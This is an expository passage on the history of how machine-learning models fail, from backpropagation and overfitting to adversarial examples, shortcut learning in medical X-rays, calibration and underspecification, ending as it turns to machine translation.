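A second layer of units solves XOR. Unit A switches on if at least one input is on, and unit B switches on if both are. The output unit subtracts B from A and returns "yes" if the result is above 0.5. With one input on, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. With both on, it is 1 − 1 = 0, and with neither on, it is also 0.

Units such as A and B are called hidden units because they lie between the input and the output. Researchers in 1969 knew that hidden units would help, but they had no efficient way to train them. The perceptron's training rule compares a unit's answer with the right one, and the training examples give the right answer only for the output, not for A and B.

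Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, calculates this missing information. It first requires replacing each unit's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slight change in a weight causes a slight change in the output. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run an example through the network and compare the output with the right answer.
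2. Calculate how a slight change in each weight leading to the output would change the error.
3. Work backwards through those connections to find how a slight change in each hidden unit's activity would change the error, and from that, the effect of each weight leading into the hidden unit.
4. Change every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose the output is too high, and a hidden unit feeds into it through a weight of 2. If we ignore the curve, raising that unit's activity by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.02. Training therefore adjusts the unit's incoming weights to make it less active on this example. If the connecting weight were −2, training would make the unit more active instead.

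With enough hidden units, a network can represent almost any relationship between inputs and outputs. This removed the limit, but it also meant engineers could rarely prove in advance what a network would get wrong. They had to train it, run it and count its mistakes.

### Errors of a rule and errors of a network

English past tenses gave researchers an early chance to compare the two kinds of mistake. Children often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. The usual explanation was that they had learned the rule "add *-ed*" and applied it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) offered a different explanation. They built a network that went through a similar stage, although it had no word list, no rules and no hidden units (McConville and Thompson, 2012, *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped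 curve'*).

Rumelhart and McClelland's network took a verb's base form and produced its past tense, both represented as sets of features that each described three neighbouring sounds. Training strengthened the connections between features that occurred together. They first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network then began to put regular endings on irregular verbs it had previously got right.

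In a long critique published in 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that the "goed" stage came from the sudden change in the training verbs, which had no counterpart in what children hear. They also pointed to errors that no child makes, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". The network could produce this form because it assembled the whole past tense from features it associated with the sounds of "mail", rather than copying the verb and adding an ending. Parts of several learned patterns could therefore end up in the same word.

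Marcus (2003), by contrast, describes a rule as a relation between variables, like an equation. The progressive form of a verb, for example, is its stem plus *-ing*, whatever the stem is. A speaker who applies such a rule to the past tense may say "goed" or "runned", but the stem always stays intact. Experiments with invented verbs support this account of regular endings. People added *-ed* as readily to the odd-sounding "ploamph" as to the ordinary-sounding "plip", whereas the 1986 network's use of the ending varied strongly with a verb's similarity to those it had learned. For irregular patterns, people relied on similarity, accepting "splung" as the past tense of "spling" but not "nust" for "nist".

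A listener who hears "goed" can guess the rule behind it and predict "comed". Errors like this network's "membled" were easy for any English speaker to notice, but they were hard to trace and gave a tester no comparable way to predict which verb would go wrong next.

Supporters of networks replied with better models and new readings of the evidence. Some added a hidden layer and varied the mix of regular and irregular verbs. One comparison found that a program that learned symbolic rules handled unseen verbs much better than networks did. A reply showed that the comparison had used a poor network and that a better one outperformed the symbolic program. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson argued that children acquire the regular ending gradually and that its use depends on a verb's sound and meaning, as a network account predicts.

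In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported that a modern network overcame most of the faults that Pinker and Prince had listed. In 2019 Maria Corkery and colleagues found that the same model matched people's treatment of invented verbs less well than an older rule-based model did, and that how well it matched varied between training runs. The error "membled" therefore came from one early design, not from neural networks in general, but the later successes did not show that people work without rules. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won the debate.

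### Overfitting, and the two parts of an error

A trained model can reproduce every answer in its training data and still be useless on new cases. If it has enough adjustable weights, it can fit coincidences in the data, such as both patients aged 43 surviving. This is called overfitting. Developers cannot detect it from the training examples, because the model gets those right. The standard check is a held-out test set, which developers set aside before training and use only to measure the finished model.

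*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used this check on models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors hoped to treat low-risk patients at home, which would be cheaper and more comfortable. The data covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. Cooper and colleagues randomly selected 9,847 for training and kept 4,352 for testing, then compared eight methods, including a neural network with eight hidden units and a program that learned if-then rules.

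The simplest method, *K*-nearest neighbours, shows why overfitting happens. It estimates a new patient's risk of death by finding the *K* most similar patients in the training data and calculating the share who died. With *K* = 5, one death more or less changes the estimate by 20 percentage points. A larger *K* makes the estimate steadier, but the additional neighbours resemble the patient less.

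Statisticians call these two sources of error variance and bias. Variance measures how much an estimate would change if the developers had happened to collect a different sample of patients. Bias is the difference between the average estimate over many such samples and the true value. For the estimated risk, the two combine as follows:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a patient's true risk of dying is 5%. The five nearest neighbours have the same risk on average, the nearest 400 have an average risk of 7%, and all 9,847 training patients have an average risk of 11%. Only the last of these averages comes from the study; the others are invented. The typical errors, in percentage points, are then roughly:

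| Neighbours used | Bias | Chance variation (square root of variance) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 400 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 9,847 | 6 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

With five neighbours the model overfits, since its estimate depends mostly on whether a few patients happened to die. With all 9,847 it estimates the same risk for everyone, despite real differences between patients. The best number is in between, and developers have to find it by experiment.

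Cooper and colleagues chose these settings without using the test set. They split the training patients into groups of 6,855 and 2,992, built models from the larger group with seven values of *K* between 10 and 800, and tested them on the smaller group, where 400 worked best overall. They decided how long to train the neural network in the same way. If they had used test set scores to choose the settings, they would have fitted chance patterns in that set, and the test results would have been too optimistic. Cooper and colleagues warned that the scores of three of their models might be biased in this way, because an earlier team had selected the models' variables using all 14,199 patients, including those in the test set.

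### From tracing faults to lowering a rate

Two teams can compare their models' scores if they use the same held-out test. From the late 1980s, researchers increasingly shared data and scoring rules. A well-known example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a simple linear classifier misread 12% of the test digits, while their best network misread 0.7%.

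When MYCIN suggested the wrong bacterium, an expert could follow its rules back to the gap that caused the mistake. A researcher whose neural network misread 70 digits could look at all 70, but had no faulty rule to find. Researchers instead changed the network's design or training, ran the test again and kept the change if the error rate fell. This worked even if nobody understood why the change helped. Comparing error rates also made it harder to promote a method with a few well-chosen examples.

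But an ordinary error rate counts every mistake equally. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, showed how misleading this could be with the rule-learning program and the same pneumonia patients. They told the program how much worse it was to call a patient who died "low risk" than to call a survivor "high risk", and had it select a new set of rules for each cost ratio. These are three of the results on the 4,352 test patients, 451 of whom died:

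| Cost ratio | Accuracy | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 4,305 | 422 (9.8%) |
| 10 | 73.6% | 2,926 | 88 (3.0%) |
| 30 | 44.6% | 1,521 | 15 (1.0%) |

The most accurate rules were nearly useless to doctors. They classified almost everyone as low risk, and identified only 29 of the 451 patients who died. Classifying every patient as low risk would have been right 89.6% of the time. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low risk. The rules that achieved this were wrong about more than half of patients, nearly always because they classified survivors as high risk.

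A shared test set can also have its own peculiarities. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested image classifiers across several popular collections of photographs, as quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The accuracy of a classifier trained to recognise cars in ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when tested on cars from PASCAL. A program could also guess better than chance which collection a photograph came from. Torralba and Efros complained that some collections had become "closed worlds unto themselves". The classifiers had still learned something general about cars, since their accuracy didn't fall to nearly zero, but a score on one collection overstated how well they would do on others.

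### The asthma rule

All eight pneumonia models did well on the held-out patients. When each model selected the 30% of patients it considered most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died. Across the range that Cooper and colleagues examined, the models' error rates differed by no more than one percentage point. Nothing in these results suggested that any of the models was dangerous.

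*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem that the 1997 paper does not mention. On one of the project's pneumonia datasets, the rule-learning program had produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious additional danger for these patients. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural network, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team asked its doctors about the rule, and that they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data.

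Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to hospital, and often directly to intensive care. They may also have sought help sooner because they were used to watching their breathing. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The records contained the patients' condition on arrival and whether they survived, but the models had no information about how aggressively doctors had treated them, so asthma appeared to be protective.

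In an example with invented numbers, 30% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die if sent home, intensive care reduces this to 5%, and 11% of other patients die in hospital. A model trained on hospital records would correctly put the asthmatic patients' risk at 5%. If doctors then sent these patients home because of the low figure, their risk would rise to 30%.

The held-out test could not reveal this error, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same kind of care. Asthmatic patients survived unusually often in the test set too, so a model that rated them low risk scored better than one that did not. Held-out tests check a pattern only against similar data, so they cannot show whether it will hold once people act on the model's predictions.

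Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption that failed, which was that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had to assume this because their data included only people in hospital, and they explained that randomly sending patients home to find out would be unethical. They also said that any model would need testing as an aid to real decisions before doctors relied on it.

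Whether the model was wrong depended on its purpose. Caruana points out that an insurance company estimating future costs would want the lower figure for asthmatic patients, since they will continue to receive intensive treatment. The same figure is dangerous if a hospital uses it to decide whom to admit.

### What readable models revealed

The team noticed the asthma rule because it was a short sentence that any member could read and question. A neural network trained on the same data would have spread the pattern over its weights. Cooper and colleagues tested a network with about 600 weights and acknowledged that it was difficult to inspect such a network to see what it had learned. According to Caruana and colleagues, the neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team judged them too risky for patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that assigns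 one visible weight to each feature. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could correct this by changing a single weight.

The team could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective and recommended sending them home.

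Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients. It calculates a risk score for each feature and for ten pairs of features, and displays each score as a graph. The model found the asthma pattern again and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspected that faster and more aggressive care explained these patterns too, but they had not confirmed it. The original rule-learning program had produced no rule linking chest pain to lower risk, so reading its rules had revealed only part of the problem.

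The graph for heart rate showed a different fault. The database stored both normal and unmeasured heart rates as zero, so about 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. If a hospital had entered a patient's actual pulse of 80, the model would have had to make a prediction without training data in that range. Testing on the held-out patients could not reveal this fault either, because their records used the same coding.

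The readable model was slightly more accurate than two alternatives, as measured by how often a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. It did so 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for random forests, a less readable method that combines many decision trees, and 84.3% for logistic regression.

The case is good evidence that opacity can hide errors. People who could read a model found a dangerous pattern that its test score had not revealed. But opacity was not the only cause, since the pattern was in both the training data and the test data. Reading the model also helped because the asthma rule contradicted something the doctors already knew. A rule that was just as wrong but sounded reasonable might have passed unnoticed, as sometimes happened with MYCIN. Nobody confirmed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern; the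 team inferred it because the less accurate rule-learning program had.

### The story about tanks

One famous example of a neural network learning the wrong thing probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to find tanks hidden among trees. It classifies every photograph correctly, including ones held back from training, but fails on a new set. Someone then notices that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

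*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story and finds no original report for any of them. The versions differ on whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether they were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather, and whether the failure emerged within hours or during a demonstration for officers. In some, the cause is how the film was developed, not the weather. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 article that already calls the story a "legend". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who co-wrote that article, retold the story in a book the same year without calling it a legend.

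The likely source is a question at a conference in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about a network that could detect tanks in pictures, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not report that anyone had tested this.

Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall did build a system to find tanks in aerial photographs, and published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The team's early studies described a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the pictures, which would have ruled out the mistake in the story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that Fredkin may have been commenting on this project, and that secrecy kept its developers from correcting the rumour, but it has no direct evidence for either.

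## Deep image classifiers, 2012 to 2020

Before 2012, most leading programs for recognising objects in photographs relied on features people had designed, such as the number of edges running in each direction. Training mainly decided how much weight each feature received. From 2010, researchers compared these programs in an annual competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants received about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Their programs then made five guesses for each test picture, and the result counted as an error if all five were wrong.

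The winners of the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011 had error rates of about 28% and 26%. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up, which used features designed by hand, had 26.2%. Their deep network, later called AlexNet, had about 60 million weights and learned its own features from the pictures. Most of its layers were convolutional, applying the same small set of weights at every position in a picture so that they could respond to a pattern wherever it appeared. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks, some of which had also trained on additional pictures. A single network trained without those pictures reached about 18%, still far below the runner-up's error rate.

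The result was persuasive because every entrant faced the same test and the organisers kept the answers secret. Other groups could also build on it easily. Backpropagation was decades old, and *Neurosymbolic AI*, in Communications of the ACM, credits the revival of neural networks largely to huge datasets and computing power, which those groups could also obtain. Within two years nearly all the competitors used deep networks. The 2015 winner had 152 layers and an error rate of 3.6%, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised on the categories.

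Engineers no longer chose which features the program used, so a network could use anything in a picture that helped to predict the label. This led to errors that did not show up in the competition score.

### Why a classifier always gives an answer

The last layer of a classifier calculates a score for each category it knows. A formula called softmax then turns the scores *z* into confidences:

confidence in category *k* = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*ₙ))

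Suppose a network classifies pictures as cats, dogs or horses, and one picture receives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives confidences of 67%, 24% and 9%. A picture of a teapot, which resembles none of the animals, might receive scores of −8, −9 and −10. The confidences would be the same, because only the differences between scores matter. The confidences for the three animals always add up to 100%, so the network cannot assign any to "none of these".

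MYCIN could reject the name of a bacterium it did not recognize, but an image classifier has no such coverage failure unless its developers build one in, for example by making it give no answer when its highest confidence is below 90%. That rule would catch the teapot, but it fails if an unfamiliar picture happens to produce widely separated scores. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an abstract pattern that standard networks classify as a guitar with high certainty. Many other pictures get the same confident answer, though to people they look like white noise, aeroplanes, cats or food.

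### Tiny changes that flip the answer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it choose a particular wrong category. Backpropagation makes this search practical because it can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the output, just as it does for each weight. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet classified them as ostriches, although people could hardly see any difference. The average change was about 0.65% of the range from black to white. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

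Szegedy and colleagues also compared the changes found by their search with random noise, using a small network that read the handwritten digits of MNIST. Changes from the search that averaged 5.8% of the range of pixel values made the network misread every digit, while random noise of 10% caused no errors. Even when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits, the network still got about half of them right.

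Some altered digits also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Digits made for a network with two layers of 200 hidden units fooled one with two layers of 100 in 20.3% of cases, and digits made for the smaller network fooled the larger one in 6.6%. Some digits even fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data, so they could not all be accidents of a single training run.

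Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how such small changes could matter. A unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs, as a perceptron does. If every one of *n* inputs changes by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the total, and the average size of a weight is *m*, then:

change in the total = ε × *m* × *n*

If ε = 0.004, about one brightness step in an ordinary digital picture, and *m* = 0.01, the total changes by only 0.004 with 100 inputs, but by 6 with the roughly 150,000 inputs of a 224 by 224 colour picture. In the earlier example, adding 6 to the score for "dog" would raise its confidence from 24% to 99%. Random changes of the same size to the picture's inputs would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.015.

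Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the parts of a deep network behave enough like a single sum for the same reasoning to apply. They tested this by calculating only the direction in which each pixel should change, then shifting every pixel's value by the same amount in one step. This is much faster than searching for the smallest change. The altered digits in their test looked different, but people could still read them.

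| Model | Test pictures | Wrong answers after the change | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | Digits | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep network | Digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Deep convolutional network | Small photographs | 87.2% | 96.6% |

The linear classifier was wrong even more often than the deep networks, so depth was not the cause of the weakness. But the deep networks were more confident in their wrong answers, and a rule that rejected answers below 90% confidence would have let many of those errors through.

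Goodfellow and colleagues then added altered digits to the training data, updating them as the network changed. This reduced the share of altered digits that the network misclassified from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in those errors was still 81.4%.

A person who looked at one of the altered digits would have known the right answer immediately, so these errors were hard to detect only where nobody was looking at the images. They were also unlikely to arise by chance, which makes them mainly a concern where somebody has a reason to attack the system.

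### Patterns that people do not notice

Goodfellow and colleagues showed how small changes to many pixels add up, but not why networks rely on features that are so easy to disturb. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these features help predict the right answer.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) defined a useful feature as one that correlates with the right label. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging small change to each picture. The shape of a cat's ears would probably be robust, because an attacker cannot alter it without making a visible change. A faint pattern in the fur might be just as useful, but an attacker could easily reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the ears over the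 fur pattern.

To test whether image classifiers learn from patterns too faint for people to notice, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each picture in a training set until a standard network gave it a different, randomly chosen category, then changed its label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat", so to a person the labels looked random. Another network trained on these pictures achieved good accuracy on ordinary pictures with the right labels. The visible animals in its training pictures had almost no connection with the labels, so it must have learned about cats from the faint patterns, which must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

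They also made a training set that kept mainly the features an attack-resistant network uses. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks much better than usual.

On this view, a network that changes its answer when someone alters a faint pattern is using real evidence that people do not use. Its answer is still wrong for anyone who wanted it to recognise the animal. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that this explanation is incomplete, because other researchers had made adversarial examples that did not use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

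People can sometimes perceive the patterns too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people tried to choose the label that a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images tested, their accuracy was well above chance.

### Shortcuts in X-rays from different hospitals

A network can also rely on a visible pattern that nobody thought to look for. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the task is about. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated one by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their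 positions instead of their shapes.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documented a similar problem in medicine. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana hospital network. The proportion labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

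A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 93.1% on new patients from those two places, but only 81.5% on patients in Indiana. The score is again how often a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

The high score was misleading even for the two original hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases, and the NIH supplied 80% of the other X-rays. A rule that used only the hospital, rating every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia, scored 86.1%. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so that identifying the hospital could not improve its score, it scored 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at the NIH.

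Another network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time at both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions of the image alone, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

To find out whether networks really used the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital:

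| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Score on new patients from both hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the held-out test and the worse it did on the Indiana X-rays. A developer who chose the network with the best test score would have chosen the worst one for a new hospital. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the experiment is strong evidence that the networks used the difference between hospitals.

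The network did well on patients it had never seen, so this was not ordinary overfitting. Training and using a network at a single hospital would not remove the danger either. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards, where pneumonia was more common. The two departments used different machines, and one stored its pictures with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the pictures by hand.

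Testing at other hospitals has limits too. A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest tube, and a network might learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network could pass tests at many of them but still miss the untreated patients who needed a diagnosis.

### Horses with a source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues looked for shortcuts by examining how classifiers reached their answers. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to people's facial expressions.

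One method for explaining an image classifier's answer starts with the answer's score and works backwards through the classifier, dividing the score among the parts that contributed to it until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the original score. Displayed as colours, they form a heatmap showing which parts of the picture mattered most.

Researchers compared a deep network with an older classifier based on statistical summaries called Fisher vectors, using a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores for horses. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag sharply lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but hardly changed the deep network's answer. When the researchers pasted the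 tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

But the deep network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded other shapes with artificial borders. Photographs of aeroplanes usually have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network learned to use the resulting borders as evidence of an aeroplane. People had inspected its heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this. The researchers discovered it only after a program grouped heatmaps with similar patterns.

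The heatmaps exposed errors that the test scores had not shown, as the readable rule about asthma had in the pneumonia project. This supports the idea that errors are hard to find partly because models are opaque. The size of the dataset also hid the problem. The source tag was visible to anyone who opened the pictures, but few people would look through thousands of photographs for something they did not expect.

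### Misplaced confidence

People who cannot check every answer may decide to check only those with low confidence. This works if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured whether deep networks met this condition. They sorted answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

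ECE = Σ (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives 100 answers. One bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 48, or 80%, are right. The other holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 60%, of which 22, or 55%, are right. Then:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

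The confidences are off by 11 percentage points on average. A reviewer who checks only the 40 less confident answers could find at most 18 of the 30 errors. The other 12 are among the more confident answers, where a confidence of 95% would imply only 3 errors.

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network based on a 1998 design, with a 110-layer network of a type introduced in 2015. On small photographs in 100 categories, the newer network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. On an easier set with ten categories, the ECEs were much closer, at 4.6% for the newer network and 3.0% for LeNet.

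The way these networks are trained may explain their overconfidence. Training penalises a network by −ln(*p*), where *p* is its confidence in the right answer. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% reduces the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the answer was already right. A large network soon classifies almost every training picture correctly, and it can then reduce the penalty further only by becoming more confident. The resulting near-certainty matches its accuracy on the training pictures but exceeds its accuracy on new ones.

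In one training run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its confidence scores became less reliable. The network was overfitting, but this made only its confidence scores worse. Guo and colleagues also linked poor calibration to changes in training methods, but did not claim to have proved the causes.

Temperature scaling, a simple repair, divides all the scores by a number *T* before applying softmax. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, setting *T* to 2 reduces the highest confidence from 67% to 51%. Developers choose the *T* that best fits a set of held-out pictures. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It did not correct any wrong answers, because the highest score remains the highest when all the scores are divided by the same positive number.

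The repair also depends on future pictures resembling the held-out ones. In the X-ray study, a network trained at one hospital was badly calibrated at the other, and a value of *T* chosen at the first might not suit the second.

### What a good test score no longer showed

A perfect score on the training data had often been a sign of overfitting in small models, but this sign became less useful. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, a linear classifier misclassified 6.7% of its training examples and 7.4% of the test examples, while a network with two hidden layers misclassified none of the training examples and only about 1.5% of the test examples.

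In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that large image networks could fit their training pictures perfectly even when the labels were random. These networks had learned nothing useful, while the same designs trained on the right labels did well on new pictures. The difference showed up in tests on held-out pictures but not in the training score. However, models that score equally well on held-out data can still behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such models.

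An example with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose a model tells stars from moons using shape and position, and both features equal +1 for every star and −1 for every moon in the training data. The model multiplies shape by *w*₁ and position by *w*₂, adds the results, and answers "star" if the total is positive. The training targets are +1 for stars and −1 for moons, and any weights with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 produce those totals.

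Because the two features always agree, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.1, training ends at 0.7 and 0.3. If they are −0.1 and 0.3, it ends at 0.3 and 0.7. The two models make identical predictions on held-out data. But for a star in a moon's position, the first model's total is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is right, and the second model's is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is wrong.

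D'Amour and colleagues tested for this in working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and medical records. They trained each model several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, then gave the copies special tests. These tests compared results for different groups of people, used data from another source, or altered each input in a way that should not affect the answer. In every application, copies with nearly the same ordinary test score performed differently on the special tests.

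This variation distinguishes underspecification from shortcuts that improve the test score. In one earlier study, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so every network that made the best use of the data would rely on it. Underspecification is less predictable. If developers test one copy thoroughly and later retrain it, the new copy may fail in ways the old one did not, even with the same score.

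### Vision models since 2020

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeated Guo and colleagues' comparison using more recent models and found that some of the newest, especially those without convolutional layers, were among the best calibrated. Networks can therefore become larger or more accurate without the decline in calibration that Guo and colleagues observed. More recently, *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) examined the mathematical properties of temperature scaling.

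Progress against deliberate attacks has been slower. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% accuracy in sorting small photographs into ten categories under a standard attack, a record at the time. *Ignition Phase* (2025) still attributes the weakness mainly to the fragile but useful features that Ilyas and colleagues described. It also notes that training on altered pictures commonly lowers accuracy on ordinary ones, which did not happen in the early experiments with digits.

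Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Communications of the ACM that many of deep learning's known problems would "essentially disappear" if developers trained systems on general data instead of training them for one task. Geirhos and colleagues were more doubtful, because even very large datasets contain shortcuts and early language models trained on general text had learned them.

Medical models still lose accuracy on new data. A network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays scored 76% on its original test set but 67% on a second set from the same institution, collected over a partly overlapping period (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*). The researchers could measure the drop because they had a second set of patients with known diagnoses. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of shortcut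 learning, reports that standard validation methods do not detect it.

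## Machine translation: one task followed through every period

Engineers have attempted translation with hand-written rules, phrase statistics, neural networks and large language models. Comparing these systems' mistakes is fairer than comparing MYCIN's with an image classifier's, because the translation systems all did the same job.

Most people who need a translation cannot read the original, so they can judge whether the translation reads well (fluency) but not whether it keeps the original's meaning (adequacy or accuracy). When a system tends to get both wrong together, readers can take a clumsy sentence as a sign that the meaning may be wrong too, but they get no such sign when a mistranslation is fluent.

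### Translation by rules

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It used a 250-word dictionary and six rules for choosing between possible translations of a word or changing the word order. The team had selected sentences that the program could handle. An operator who knew no Russian punched them onto cards, and the computer printed results such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might translate important kinds of text within three to five years.

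Larger rule-based systems looked up each word in a dictionary, worked out the sentence's grammatical structure, and then applied rules to rebuild it in the other language. A made-up German sentence shows how this could fail: *Die Ärztin setzte das Medikament am Montag nicht ab*, or "The doctor did not stop the medication on Monday". German splits the verb *absetzen*, "to discontinue", into *setzte* near the start of the sentence and *ab* at the end. If the dictionary contained the word for a male doctor but not *Ärztin*, a female doctor, and no rule joined the two parts of the verb, the program might print "The Ärztin set the medicine on Monday not off". The untranslated word is a coverage failure, and the rest is garbled enough to make any reader suspect an error.

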